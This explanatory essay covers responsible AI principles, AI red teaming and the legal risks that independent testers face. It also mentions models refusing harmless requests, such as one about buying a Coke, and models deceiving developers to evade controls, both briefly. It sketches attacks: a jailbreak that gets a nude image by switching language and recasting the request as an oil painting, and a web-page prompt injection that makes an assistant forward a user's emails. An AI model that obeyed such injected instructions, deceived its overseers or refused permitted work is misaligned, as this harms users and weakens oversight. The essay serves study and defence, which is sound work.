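# Responsible AI principles and adversarial testing: scope, protection of testers and disclosure

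## Responsible AI principles and red teaming explained

Responsible AI principles are a company's or public body's stated commitments about how artificial intelligence should behave and be built. Most lists include fairness, safety, privacy and accountability. Red teaming, also called adversarial testing, means deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful or forbidden behavior in order to find its flaws. A flaw is any unwanted behavior, such as an insulting joke or a leaked password. A company can easily publish a commitment to fairness, and red teaming is one of the main ways to find out whether its systems meet it.

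### Principles, usage policies and terms of service

Microsoft adopted its AI principles in 2018, a year after launching a committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts that helped write them. The six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft's *What is responsible AI?* describes each in a sentence or two. Fairness includes quality of service and minimizing stereotypes. Transparency means that the makers of a system are open about its uses and limits. Accountability is defined, somewhat circularly, as applying the principles consistently in everything the company does. The Responsible AI Standard, a set of company-wide rules, is supposed to turn the principles into engineering practice.

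Governments have their own lists. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 member countries are mostly wealthy ones, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles:

- inclusive growth and well-being
- respect for law, human rights and democracy, which takes in fairness and privacy
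- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

A 2024 revision extended the OECD's AI principles to cover misuse, intentional or not, and asked for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions endorse the principles, including the European Union. An OECD recommendation has no legal force, but it is a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to meet once they sign up.

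The third text is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes its use as voluntary. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" (SI for super intelligence), for public comment. The 2023 version lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, protection of privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. It discusses conflicts between these characteristics more openly than the other two texts do. For example, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that sets out the seven, notes that when a developer has little data, privacy protections may make the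 system less accurate and so affect how fairly it treats people. Analysis can show how large such a tradeoff is but not how to resolve it, which NIST leaves to the values at play in each setting.

These principles give testers little guidance. NIST notes that ideas of fairness differ among cultures and may change with the application, and a promise to minimize stereotyping doesn't specify how many pictures of male surgeons are too many. Before testing begins, someone has to turn the principle into a list of harms and a test plan.

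A usage policy is more concrete than a principle. It lists the permitted and forbidden uses of a company's AI, and it applies to customers, whereas principles apply to the developer. The company enforces the policy through its terms of service, the legal rules that customers accept along with the product. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that breaking the usage policy breaks the terms, and that the company can respond by closing the account or going to court. For example, a privacy principle commits the developer to building a system that doesn't leak personal data. The usage policy might forbid customers to compile a dossier on a neighbor with that system, and the terms let the company close the account of a customer who does.

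Usage policies also tend to prohibit much more than the law does, and they generally forbid inputs that elicit bad outputs. This puts outsiders who want to check the developer's promises in an awkward position, because they have to ask for forbidden outputs to run the test.

### From war games to conversation

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colors used in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The phrase "red team" is more recent and seems to be American. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier historians in dating it to the 1960s, when the US military used it for the side that played the Soviet Union in exercises. The idea may be older still. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie,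 Shaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions as an ancestor the devil's advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood.

People in these roles are all allowed to attack a plan that their own side likes. Israeli intelligence created a unit to do this after its analysts failed to foresee the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and the US Defense Department set up formal red teams after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

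Red teaming entered computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began to send red teams against classified systems. Red teams later also tricked employees with fake emails and tested the locks on buildings. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described red teaming as a common tool. Security experts or an organization's own members plan and carry out attacks on the organization, within limits meant to prevent lasting damage. The report judged that red teaming of AI would be generally beneficial, but left open what skills a person needs to undermine an AI system and how far they overlap with the skills needed to build one.

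OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the 2023 meeting of DEF CON, a large hacker conference, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to get harmful content out of the leading language models. They mainly used ordinary language, and the organizers had removed enough technical barriers that novices could join in, including children who had never written a program.

The target had changed as well. A security red team tries to break into a system, and people can usually agree afterwards on whether it succeeded. AI red teams still do some of that work, but they spend more and more of their effort provoking answers that are hateful, pornographic, biased or wrong. Users can get such answers by accident, so testers don't always have to imagine a malicious user. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, no longer in force, made this wider target part of US policy by defining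 AI red teaming to cover "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as security vulnerabilities.

This widening made failure harder to define than it usually is in computer security. Any bank would agree that the theft of its customers' records is a failure, but whether a joke about a religion is one depends on who is judging. Gillespie and colleagues observe that AI companies readily admit their systems will produce harmful content but rarely discuss how they decide what counts as harmful.

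Specialists disagree about how much AI red teaming should borrow from cybersecurity. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialized branch of cybersecurity red teaming and would improve by acting like one, for instance by also attacking the ordinary software around a model. Majumdar and colleagues also think that testers focus too much on the model. They would start before anyone has built anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. Both complaints seem fair, since a chatbot with acceptable outputs can still run on an unprotected server. But security experience helps less in deciding which outputs are unwanted, and much of AI red teaming depends on that decision.

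### Benchmarks and audits

People often use "red teaming" loosely for any safety test. Feffer and colleagues reviewed the research literature and six exercises that companies and conference organizers had made public, and found no agreement on scope, structure or what would count as success. They call the habit of offering red teaming as the answer to every possible risk "security theater". Two related practices should be distinguished from red teaming.

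A benchmark gives every model the same questions or tasks and scores the answers in the same way, so the scores can be compared between models or between versions of one model. Members of a red team improvise, following up whatever seems to be working. This helps them find problems that the writer of a benchmark didn't think of, but it also makes their results poor statistics. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues describe, testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Their tally of successes reflects where they looked more than how often the model fails. Finding no failures is also weak evidence that a model is safe, since nobody can list everything it might do wrong.

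Red teaming and fixed tests can each supply material for the other. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published 38,961 attacks from one of its early red-teaming exercises so that others could try them on their own models, which turned the improvised attacks into something close to a fixed test.

An audit checks whether a system or an organization complies with a standard. Red teaming has no such standard and yields no certificate. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that treating a red team as an audit makes people share less about possible weaknesses, presumably because people don't volunteer information to an examiner who may fail them. Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to be blameless for much the same reason. They add that an organization need not fix everything its red team finds, though an auditor could hardly accept leaving failures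 unfixed.

### Who does the testing

In-house testers are employees of the developer. They have salaries and job security, they usually understand how the models work, and some can see the system's inner workings. But Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may be in no position to refuse a red-teaming assignment, and that confidentiality agreements can prevent them from raising concerns in public. Many also have little training in law, languages, history or ethics, so they may miss flaws such as a slur in a dialect that nobody on the team speaks.

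Contracted testers are outsiders whom the developer hires or invites, and their conditions vary widely. Subject experts are at one end of the range. OpenAI brought in more than 50 of them before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, mostly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that polices abuse on online platforms. Experts tend to get plenty of time and normally reach the model through an API, which lets a program send it requests. Sometimes the developer gives them a version without its safety guardrails. Gillespie and colleagues note that the reward may be credits for using the model, prestige or a job lead rather than money. Companies in the six exercises didn't disclose what their experts cost.

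Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, are at the other end. Anthropic recruited several hundred of them, without special training, to produce the attacks it published, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Crowdworkers get only API access, and either the task or the worker has a time limit. Their pay, given as an hourly rate, is the only kind the companies usually disclosed. Some of this work now goes to outside vendors, often overseas, where labor protections are harder to assert. Volunteers at organized events such as DEF CON work under similar limits without pay.

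Independent testers are outsiders who test without being asked. Most are academics, journalists or hobbyists with ordinary accounts, and the developer usually doesn't pay them. Longpre and colleagues, many of whom do this work, write that when a request fails, the tester often can't tell whether the model declined, a separate filter caught the wording or the user interface cut off the reply. They add that the company may change the model halfway through a study. Even so, independent testers have shown that some safeguards fail when a user switches to a language with little training data, and that customers could remove a model's safety training through the company's own customization service.

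Developers also automate the work by having one language model write attacks on another, while a classifier, a program trained to recognize offensive text, checks the replies. No one is paid per attack, so the main cost is computing power. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, this method usually required full access to the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so it is mostly limited to developers and to models that anyone can download. The method is also limited by its classifier, because one trained on rude conversations will catch rudeness but may miss a polite answer that is dangerous.

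### One tester and an image generator

Suppose an independent tester uses an image generator, which turns written descriptions into pictures, to make fifty pictures of a surgeon and fifty of a cleaner. The tester then counts the men, the women and the skin tones. A fairness principle that mentions stereotyping, as Microsoft's does, covers this test, but a usage policy doesn't prohibit a picture of a surgeon. A company that based its tests only on the usage policy would never run this one, so the choice of starting document affects what gets tested.

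Next the tester asks for a nude picture of a famous singer, and the generator refuses. The tester tries again in another language, then describes the scene as an oil painting, and the third attempt works. An employee who did this would be doing their job, and a contractor would have written permission. The independent tester has broken the usage policy, and therefore the terms of service. Their only defense is good faith, meaning that they aimed to get flaws fixed without hurting anyone. The company may still ban them unless it has offered a safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue or ban testers who follow set conditions.

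The tester also has to decide whom to tell. A private report gives the company time to fix the flaw, but the company may do nothing. Publishing the finding warns the singer and everyone in the same position, but it also reveals the working phrase to people who want such pictures.

A tester can record a chatbot's insult as evidence with little harm, but a harmful picture from an image generator is both the evidence and the harm, and it is stored on the tester's computer. If the tester checked whether the generator would make sexual images of children, a successful test would be a crime in many countries, whatever the motive. Such uncertainty already seems to influence testers' choices. Longpre and colleagues, drawing on informal conversations among testers, describe an incentive to choose milder attacks over dangerous ones and to test text rather than images.

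## How principles decide which harms are tested

Developers turn a principle into tests in stages. They write a policy, list the harms, design test cases, choose a rule for judging outputs, rate how bad each failure would be, and decide whether to release the system. The principle leaves choices open at every stage, and a harm dropped early is unlikely to be added back later.

### From a principle to a release decision

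The written policy turns a value into rules for the system's behavior. For an image generator, a company might interpret fairness as a rule that pictures of workers shouldn't follow stereotypes, and safety as a ban on sexual pictures of real people. These rules often overlap with the usage policy.

The list of harms covers what can go wrong and who would suffer. Gillespie and colleagues note that early AI red teams had to make up their own lists because designers were still unsure which harms to look for. Microsoft's red team has since settled on a standard way to describe each finding, set out in a January 2025 white paper on its tests of 100 products. The team records the system, the person using it (whether or not they are an attacker), the technique, the weakness and the effect.

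A test case is a specific input, or a recipe for producing one, together with an assumption about the attacker. Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 research papers and found no agreement on this assumption. Many researchers assume that an attacker can only type requests. Others assume that the attacker can corrupt the training data, or has enough computing power to search for strings of characters that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. A model can pass under one assumption and fail under another, so a report that a model withstood attack means little unless it also describes the assumed attacker.

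The judging rule determines which outputs count as failures. If any nudity from an image generator counts as a failure, graders will agree most of the time, but they will also fail anatomy diagrams and copies of Renaissance nudes. A rule against only sexual nudity lets the diagrams pass, but graders will disagree more often about which images are sexual. Using a classifier doesn't avoid the problem, because people had to label the examples it learned from.

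The next step is to rate severity, for which the industry has no common scale. A team can consider how bad the harm is, how many people it would reach, whether anyone can undo it and how much skill it takes to cause. Feffer and colleagues include the acceptable level of risk in their list of questions for planning a red team, to be settled before testing starts. That seems right, because a team that sets the limit after seeing the results can pick one that the system happens to meet.

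Finally, someone compares the ratings with the limit and decides whether to release the system, add safeguards, delay or cancel. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, the testers found problematic or risky behavior, and in none of them did the company decide against release. These cases may overstate how rarely testing stops a release, because the researchers relied on public reports and news stories, and a company that cancels a model has little reason to publish a report about testing it. Their explanation is still plausible. Employees may never recommend blocking a release, because they have a conflict of interest, and outsiders who would recommend it often have no power to block it.

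### A test plan for an image generator

The table below shows all the steps for two principles, using an imaginary image generator. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Fairness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Pictures of people at work should not follow stereotypes | No sexual pictures of real people |
| Harm | Women rarely appear in high-status jobs | A user makes a fake nude of someone who never agreed to it |
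| Test cases | 20 jobs, 200 pictures of each; the request never mentions sex | 10 ways of disguising the request, 30 attempts with each, using photos of consenting adults |
| Judging rule | Compare the share of women with a target | One recognizable nude is a failure |
| Result | 68 of 200 surgeons are women (34%) | 6 of 300 attempts succeed (2%) |
| Severity, from 1 to 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Decision | Release, and retest in three months | No release until engineers fix the filter |

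The fairness test can fail only on a pattern across many pictures, because a single picture of a male surgeon is not a flaw. The test for fake nudes fails if even one of its 300 attempts produces one.

Whether 34% is a failure depends on the target. With 200 pictures, the margin of error is about seven percentage points in either direction. If the target is the actual share of women among surgeons in the company's main market, say 30%, the generator is within the margin and passes. If the target is an even split, it misses by 16 points and clearly fails. More pictures would narrow the margin but wouldn't settle which target is right. A company could defend either as a reading of "minimizing stereotypes", since the first reproduces the world as it is and the second avoids repeating its inequalities.

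Checking more jobs also produces more false alarms. If the team checks 20 jobs and uses the usual 95% margin, it should expect about one false alarm even from a generator that meets every target exactly. Reporting only the worst result will therefore make a fair generator look biased, but the team will hide real bias if it dismisses every result as a possible false alarm.

Microsoft's red team describes a small test of this type in its white paper. The team asked an image generator for a picture of a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning anyone's sex, and checked which sex appeared in each role. The request is ordinary and doesn't trick the system, so a red team that thought only about attackers would have had no reason to try it.

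For the safety test, suppose engineers repair the filter and all 300 attempts now fail. The result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after *n* attempts with no successes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*. If users made a million such attempts a month, a 1% success rate would produce 10,000 fake nudes. The calculation assumes that the test attempts resemble what real users try. A red team's attempts usually don't, so the uncertainty is larger.

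Many organizations rank risks by multiplying severity by frequency. The stereotype has a severity of 2 and, because it appears constantly, might get a frequency of 5, for a score of 10. The fake nude has a severity of 5 but is rare, so its frequency is 1 and its score is 5. By this formula, the engineers should work on the surgeon stereotype first. The table instead uses the rule that any failure with a severity of 5 blocks release, however rare it is. Neither method follows from the principles of fairness and safety, but the choice between them determines what the company fixes before launch.

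For legal reasons, the plan doesn't test for sexual images of children. It also doesn't cover skin tone, age or disability, or whether the generator works as well for requests in Swahili as in English, though Microsoft's definition of fairness includes quality of service. Someone with a limited budget chose these omissions, and a reader who saw only the results wouldn't know about them.

### Social harms

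Companies, legislators and security agencies start from different harms, so their test plans differ. Microsoft's plans are broad. According to Microsoft, its AI red team, formed in 2018, was among the first in the industry to cover both security and responsible AI. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* breaks down the white paper's 80 operations, which the team carried out from 2021 onward. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants, 15%.

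Knowing how a model will be used affects which harms the team can see. A language model that invents a fact is a nuisance in a party game but a danger in a program that summarizes medical records, and a tester who has only the bare model can't tell where it will be used. In another case in the white paper, testers looked at how a chatbot answered a user in distress, again without attacking it. They needed some idea of what a good reply would be, which a security manual was unlikely to give them.

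Microsoft describes red teaming as a first step, after which other teams measure, manage and govern the risks. In the surgeon example, a red teamer would notice the pattern in a dozen pictures, and a measurement team would then generate the 4,000 pictures needed to cover all 20 jobs. This division of labor is sensible, but the measurement team may never test for a harm that no red teamer noticed.

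NIST published an even broader list in July 2024, in a companion to its risk framework that covers generative AI, the kind that produces text, pictures or other content. Its twelve risks include harmful bias, leaks of private data, confidently stated falsehoods, help with chemical or biological weapons, and damage to the environment and to intellectual property. A red team can't do much about some of these. For example, prompting a chatbot won't reveal how much electricity its training used. The list doesn't rank the risks, and it is useful mainly for checking what a test plan has skipped.

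Feffer and colleagues think researchers already spend too much effort on harms that people disagree about. They sorted the 104 papers by type of risk. A "dissentive" risk is one whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech or bloody pictures. A "consentive" risk is one that people agree a properly working system should never produce, such as private information or code with security holes. They counted 69 papers on dissentive risks only, 19 on consentive risks only, 14 on both and 2 on neither. They also note that guarding against disputed harms leads models to refuse harmless requests, including one about buying a can of Coke.

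The count shows that researchers concentrated on one type of harm, but it is less clear that they were wrong to do so. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the two types lie on a spectrum, and some of their examples could move along it. A computer security teacher may well want code with vulnerabilities, while many people worry about bomb-making instructions, which Feffer and colleagues class as dissentive. Disagreement about a harm also doesn't mean that the harm is small. People argue about stereotypes partly because stereotypes affect so many of them.

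People disagree about whether some outputs are harmful, which raises the question of whose view decides. Feffer and colleagues mention a benchmark that measures how well a model matches Chinese values, and cite a warning that other tests may reflect the values of the English-speaking or Western world. A developer that sells one chatbot in 100 countries has to choose one or more rules for judging harm.

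### Catastrophic harms

Legislators have mostly avoided such disputes by concentrating on deaths and very large losses. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) contains a definition that a tester could almost work from. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

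- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

A frontier model is one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenues above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework.

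The words "single incident" exclude many harms. If a thousand criminals each used a model to steal $2 million, they would do twice the damage the definition requires, but arguably in a thousand separate incidents. Stereotyped pictures and fake nudes would never qualify, no matter how many people saw them.

The law also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Under this definition, a red teamer who gets a model to describe a poison has shown very little until someone checks what a library or search engine would have provided. A sensible test plan would therefore need a comparison group, or at least an expert who knows what is already public. A company's usage policy has no such exception, so the same answer can violate the policy without counting as a catastrophic risk under the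 law.

California defined the harm but left the tests to the companies. A large developer sets its own thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and it must describe them. A company's own definition can require far more harm than California's. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling its most dangerous capabilities, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that injured 200 people would easily meet California's definition but fall far short of OpenAI's.

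A red team's discovery doesn't generally trigger SB 53's duty to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, either. Most of the incidents the law covers require actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Even then, the law excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. This is reasonable, since developers would be reluctant to run such tests if success counted as an incident, but it means the state would learn of bad test results mainly from developers' own summaries.

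The European Union uses a longer list. Developers can sign its July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the areas to consider as public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being, and gives harm to democratic processes as an example. Signatories must write scenarios of how each risk they identify might cause harm in real settings.

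A European test plan can therefore include discrimination as a threat to fundamental rights, but only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk, roughly one large enough to affect society as a whole. The developer must treat bioweapons as a systemic risk. A developer that doesn't want to test for discrimination as a systemic risk could argue, perhaps correctly, that its model's biases are too ordinary to qualify.

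The lists also differ on manipulation. It is one of the EU's four compulsory risks but isn't in California's definition. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks and said it would handle the problem through other policies. The same model can therefore get a different test plan depending on which document its developer starts from, though a company operating in both the EU and California has to test for manipulation because the EU requires it.

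The European code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers only providers of models with systemic risk, not the AI systems that other companies build from those models. Three quarters of the products in Microsoft's white paper were apps, features, plugins or copilots. If a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice because of how the hospital connected it to patient records, the chapter doesn't apply, though other parts of the AI Act may.

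### Security flaws and hacking ability

A security flaw lets someone get data or control that they shouldn't have. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a web page, and an AI assistant that reads the page might obey it and forward its user's emails. A rule for judging this attack is easy to write, because testers can check whether the emails reached the attacker. Such flaws also fit existing computer security practices, including bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting problems.

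Bug bounties show which problems a company is willing to pay to find. When OpenAI opened its bounty program in April 2023, it paid for security holes, such as one that exposed other people's chat histories. The content of the model's answers was out of scope, so getting the model to write racist jokes earned nothing. OpenAI had a practical reason, since a wrong or offensive answer often has no single fix and a bounty program needs reports that somebody can resolve. Anthropic's August 2024 bounty did cover harmful answers, but only those that might lead to a catastrophe. It offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, methods that get around a model's safeguards across many different requests, in high-risk areas such as weapons and cybersecurity.

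A bounty can also cover fairness. In 2021 Twitter ran one for bias in the program that cropped users' photos, with a first prize of $3,500. The winner showed that the program favored younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned faces. So companies that exclude social harms from their bounties do so by choice. That choice may be defensible, because a bias report takes longer to judge than a leaked password, but the difficulty can be overcome.

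Governments have begun to test models' ability to break into other people's systems. This is easy to confuse with a security flaw, but a model can be excellent at it and have no security flaws. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told federal agencies to develop a classified way of measuring this ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Their participation is voluntary, and the order says that the relevant section does not authorize a licensing requirement.

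The administration finalized the tests in early August. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that a White House official gave no immediate details about the metrics or how the government would report the results. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems in connection with testing.

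The government has told the public little about the scope of these tests. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three anonymous sources familiar with the policy, who said it would exempt open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The framework was still secret, so the final text may differ. One rationale for such an exemption is that open models were less capable than the best American ones. But a developer can't recall an open model after releasing it, which is a reason to test it before release. The White House had still not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A later attempt to obtain it failed, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

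Some secrecy makes sense because a developer could train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on a published hacking test, and attackers could study the test too. The harder problem is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch mistakes. Mingyan Liu makes this objection in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published in October 2026 by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. Liu would bring in federally funded research centers as assessors because they already do classified work and don't depend on money from the developers. That would probably make the measurements more reliable, but their scope would still be just as narrow.

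The range of harms tested under US policy narrowed when the sponsor changed. President Biden's definition of red teaming included discriminatory outputs, while the benchmark in the 2026 order covers only hacking.

### Whether red teams find only what their sponsors call harm

That episode suggests a general argument against relying on red teams, which goes roughly like this:

1. A red team searches for the harms in its brief.
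2. Its sponsor, the company or agency that pays for the test, writes the brief.
3. The sponsor also writes the rule that decides which outputs count as failures.
4. So a red team finds only what its sponsor already calls harm.

Even a company that sincerely wants to find every flaw will base its list of harms to test on its own idea of what a flaw is.

The argument that principles decide which harms are tested is weakest where it assumes that red teams stick to a brief. Some sponsors give them little direction. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers no list of harms and had them judge the replies themselves. Red teams also find problems their sponsors didn't expect. In each of the six exercises Feffer and colleagues examined, the red team found harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

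But most of those surprises could be new routes to familiar harms. If a tester learns that a chatbot will explain bomb-making when asked for a poem about it, the sponsor has learned something important about its filter, but the harm was already known. Testers less often find a kind of harm that nobody had listed, and an open brief doesn't guarantee that they will. Testers in a hurry tend to repeat what works, and in the crowdsourced exercises they spent only about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Two of the other exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release. Feffer and colleagues point out that none of the six exercises combined a large, varied crowd with open instructions and plenty of time.

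Public exercises also reduce the sponsor's control by changing who does the testing. The volunteers at DEF CON brought experiences that a company's own staff may lack, but each spent less than an hour on a single task that the organizers had chosen. Digital Government Hub's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* summarizes a report that goes further, calling for the public to help assess harms and hold companies accountable, and for organizers to address differences in power between companies and the people their systems affect. The number of participants is a poor measure of the public's influence, because a company can invite 2,000 people and still decide alone what to do with their findings.

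Multilingual exercises give more specific results. In late 2024 Singapore's media regulator and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 people from nine Asian countries, many of them specialists in language or culture, to look for cultural bias in four language models. They worked in English and in regional languages, so they could catch insults that an English-speaking team would miss. Still, the organizers had chosen bias as the subject in advance, and the participants determined only which specific forms of it to report.

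This suggests that a sponsor's list strongly influences where a red team spends its time but doesn't fully determine what the team finds. The judging rule has a larger effect than the search. A tester can find something that isn't on the list, but the finding is lost if the reporting form has no category for it. A classifier used as the judge discards such findings automatically. Two of the papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed try to avoid this by defining harm only after the researchers have seen what the model does. This approach is slow and requires a lot of human judgment, so it is unlikely to replace fixed lists, but it is an exception to the argument that principles decide which harms are tested.

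Feffer and colleagues' charge of "security theater" is almost the opposite of the complaint above that a brief is too narrow. They worry that it is often too vague. If nobody has said what the red team was looking for or what would count as failure, the company can announce that it did red teaming and no one can contradict it. They recognize a tradeoff, since precise instructions steer testers toward the sponsor's priorities and vague ones make the results hard to interpret. They propose that the organizer answer a long set of questions, including why this flaw took priority over others, who was on the team and who was left out, and how anyone will know whether a fix worked.

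The questions would expose testing done for show, since a company that can't name its criteria for success had none. They would do less about a narrow list of harms, because a company can perfectly document a test that covers only bioweapons. Their suggestion that reports name the significant risks testers knowingly left unexamined would help more with that. A sponsor could also reserve part of the testers' time, say a fifth, for anything the testers think is harmful, and have people outside the product team decide which of those findings go on the next list. The sponsor would still decide what to fix, and the best check on that is probably a second tester with a different sponsor or none.

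### What system cards include

An outsider would look in a developer's system card to see which harms made it through all these stages. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, before or when they release a new frontier model. They can do this in a system card. They must also list the languages the model supports, but the law doesn't require them to publish fairness results or tests of whether the model's safeguards work in those languages.

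Cards often go beyond that minimum, but their depth varies. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 reported detailed tests of biological and cyber risks alongside a fairness test called BBQ, in which a model reads a short story about people from two groups and answers a multiple-choice question about them. If the story doesn't contain the answer, a model that picks the stereotyped person instead of "unknown" shows bias. The test is cheap to run and repeatable, but people seldom give chatbots multiple-choice questions, and a model can pick "unknown" every time and still write weaker reference letters for women. The card's multilingual section measured how much the model knew in each language, not whether it would refuse a dangerous request in a language such as Yoruba.

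Cards and similar reports also tend to leave out what a reader needs to judge the testing. Companies published specific examples of harmful behavior in only half of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, and they never gave the full cost. They often described their fixes too vaguely for anyone to tell whether they had dealt with the problem. A company can easily justify withholding a working attack, but there seems to be little danger in publishing the budget or a list of the harms that nobody tested.

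## The laws and contract terms that put testers at risk

Anyone can open an account and test a model for harms that its system card leaves out. An independent tester who does this risks a ban or a lawsuit from the developer. Two federal laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, might also apply. Developers have banned testers, but the legal risks are harder to measure because the fear of a lawsuit can deter people from testing even if nobody sues.

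### Usage policies and account bans

A tester can break a usage policy with a single prompt. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), a report on requests for exemptions from copyright law, describes a study in which researchers took thirteen scenarios forbidden by OpenAI's usage policy, including hate speech, malware and financial advice, and tried to make chatbots produce each one. They could have lost their accounts for any of these attempts.

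The best-documented ban involved Reid Southen, an artist who tested whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted material. After Southen reported the first results, Midjourney closed Southen's account. It also added a warning to its terms that users who try to violate other people's intellectual property rights could face legal action or a permanent ban. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

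Another team left Ernie, the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot, out of its main experiment and ran only a small test on it. Ernie was designed mainly for Chinese, and Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks. The same team attacked chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble, and the Copyright Office lists several other studies that did much the same. Bans are therefore not the usual result of testing, but published studies probably understate how often they happen, since a project cut short by a ban may never have been published.

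Some companies block the tester's email address, IP address and credit card, and may offer no appeal. An academic can also lose an account that unrelated research depends on. Longpre and colleagues wrote that the cost of suspensions quickly reaches hundreds of dollars, but the Copyright Office pointed out that they gave no source. Longpre and colleagues also observed that independent testing concentrates on Meta's downloadable models, which researchers can run on their own computers without an account. If so, the threat of a ban steers outside testers away from closed models, including some of the most widely used ones.

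### Breach of contract

Terms of service are a contract, so a company could also sue a tester who breaks them, for example by entering forbidden prompts, sending automated requests faster than the terms allow, or opening a new account after a ban. To win substantial damages, the company would normally have to prove that the breach cost it money. A few hundred rude replies cost almost nothing to generate, but the company might try to claim for revenue lost from customers who left after reading about them.

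In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from the site for its reports on hate speech. X alleged breach of contract and blamed the group for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. A federal district judge dismissed the case in March 2024, after about eight months of litigation, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. A graduate student testing a system with an ordinary account might not be able to afford that long a defense.

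No AI developer seems to have brought such a suit against a good-faith tester. OpenAI came closest in February 2024, when it told a court that The New York Times had hacked its products to get evidence for a copyright case. But OpenAI was the defendant in that case, and the Copyright Office called the hacking allegation vague.

Even if hacking or copyright law changed, testers could still be liable for breaching a developer's terms of service. At an April 2024 hearing, a lawyer for a group of copyright owners told the Copyright Office that the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability". Only the developer can waive its contract terms, which is what a voluntary safe harbor does.

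### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, is the main federal law against hacking. Under the act, it is a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed the access one has. Victims can also sue, though they usually must show at least $5,000 in losses.

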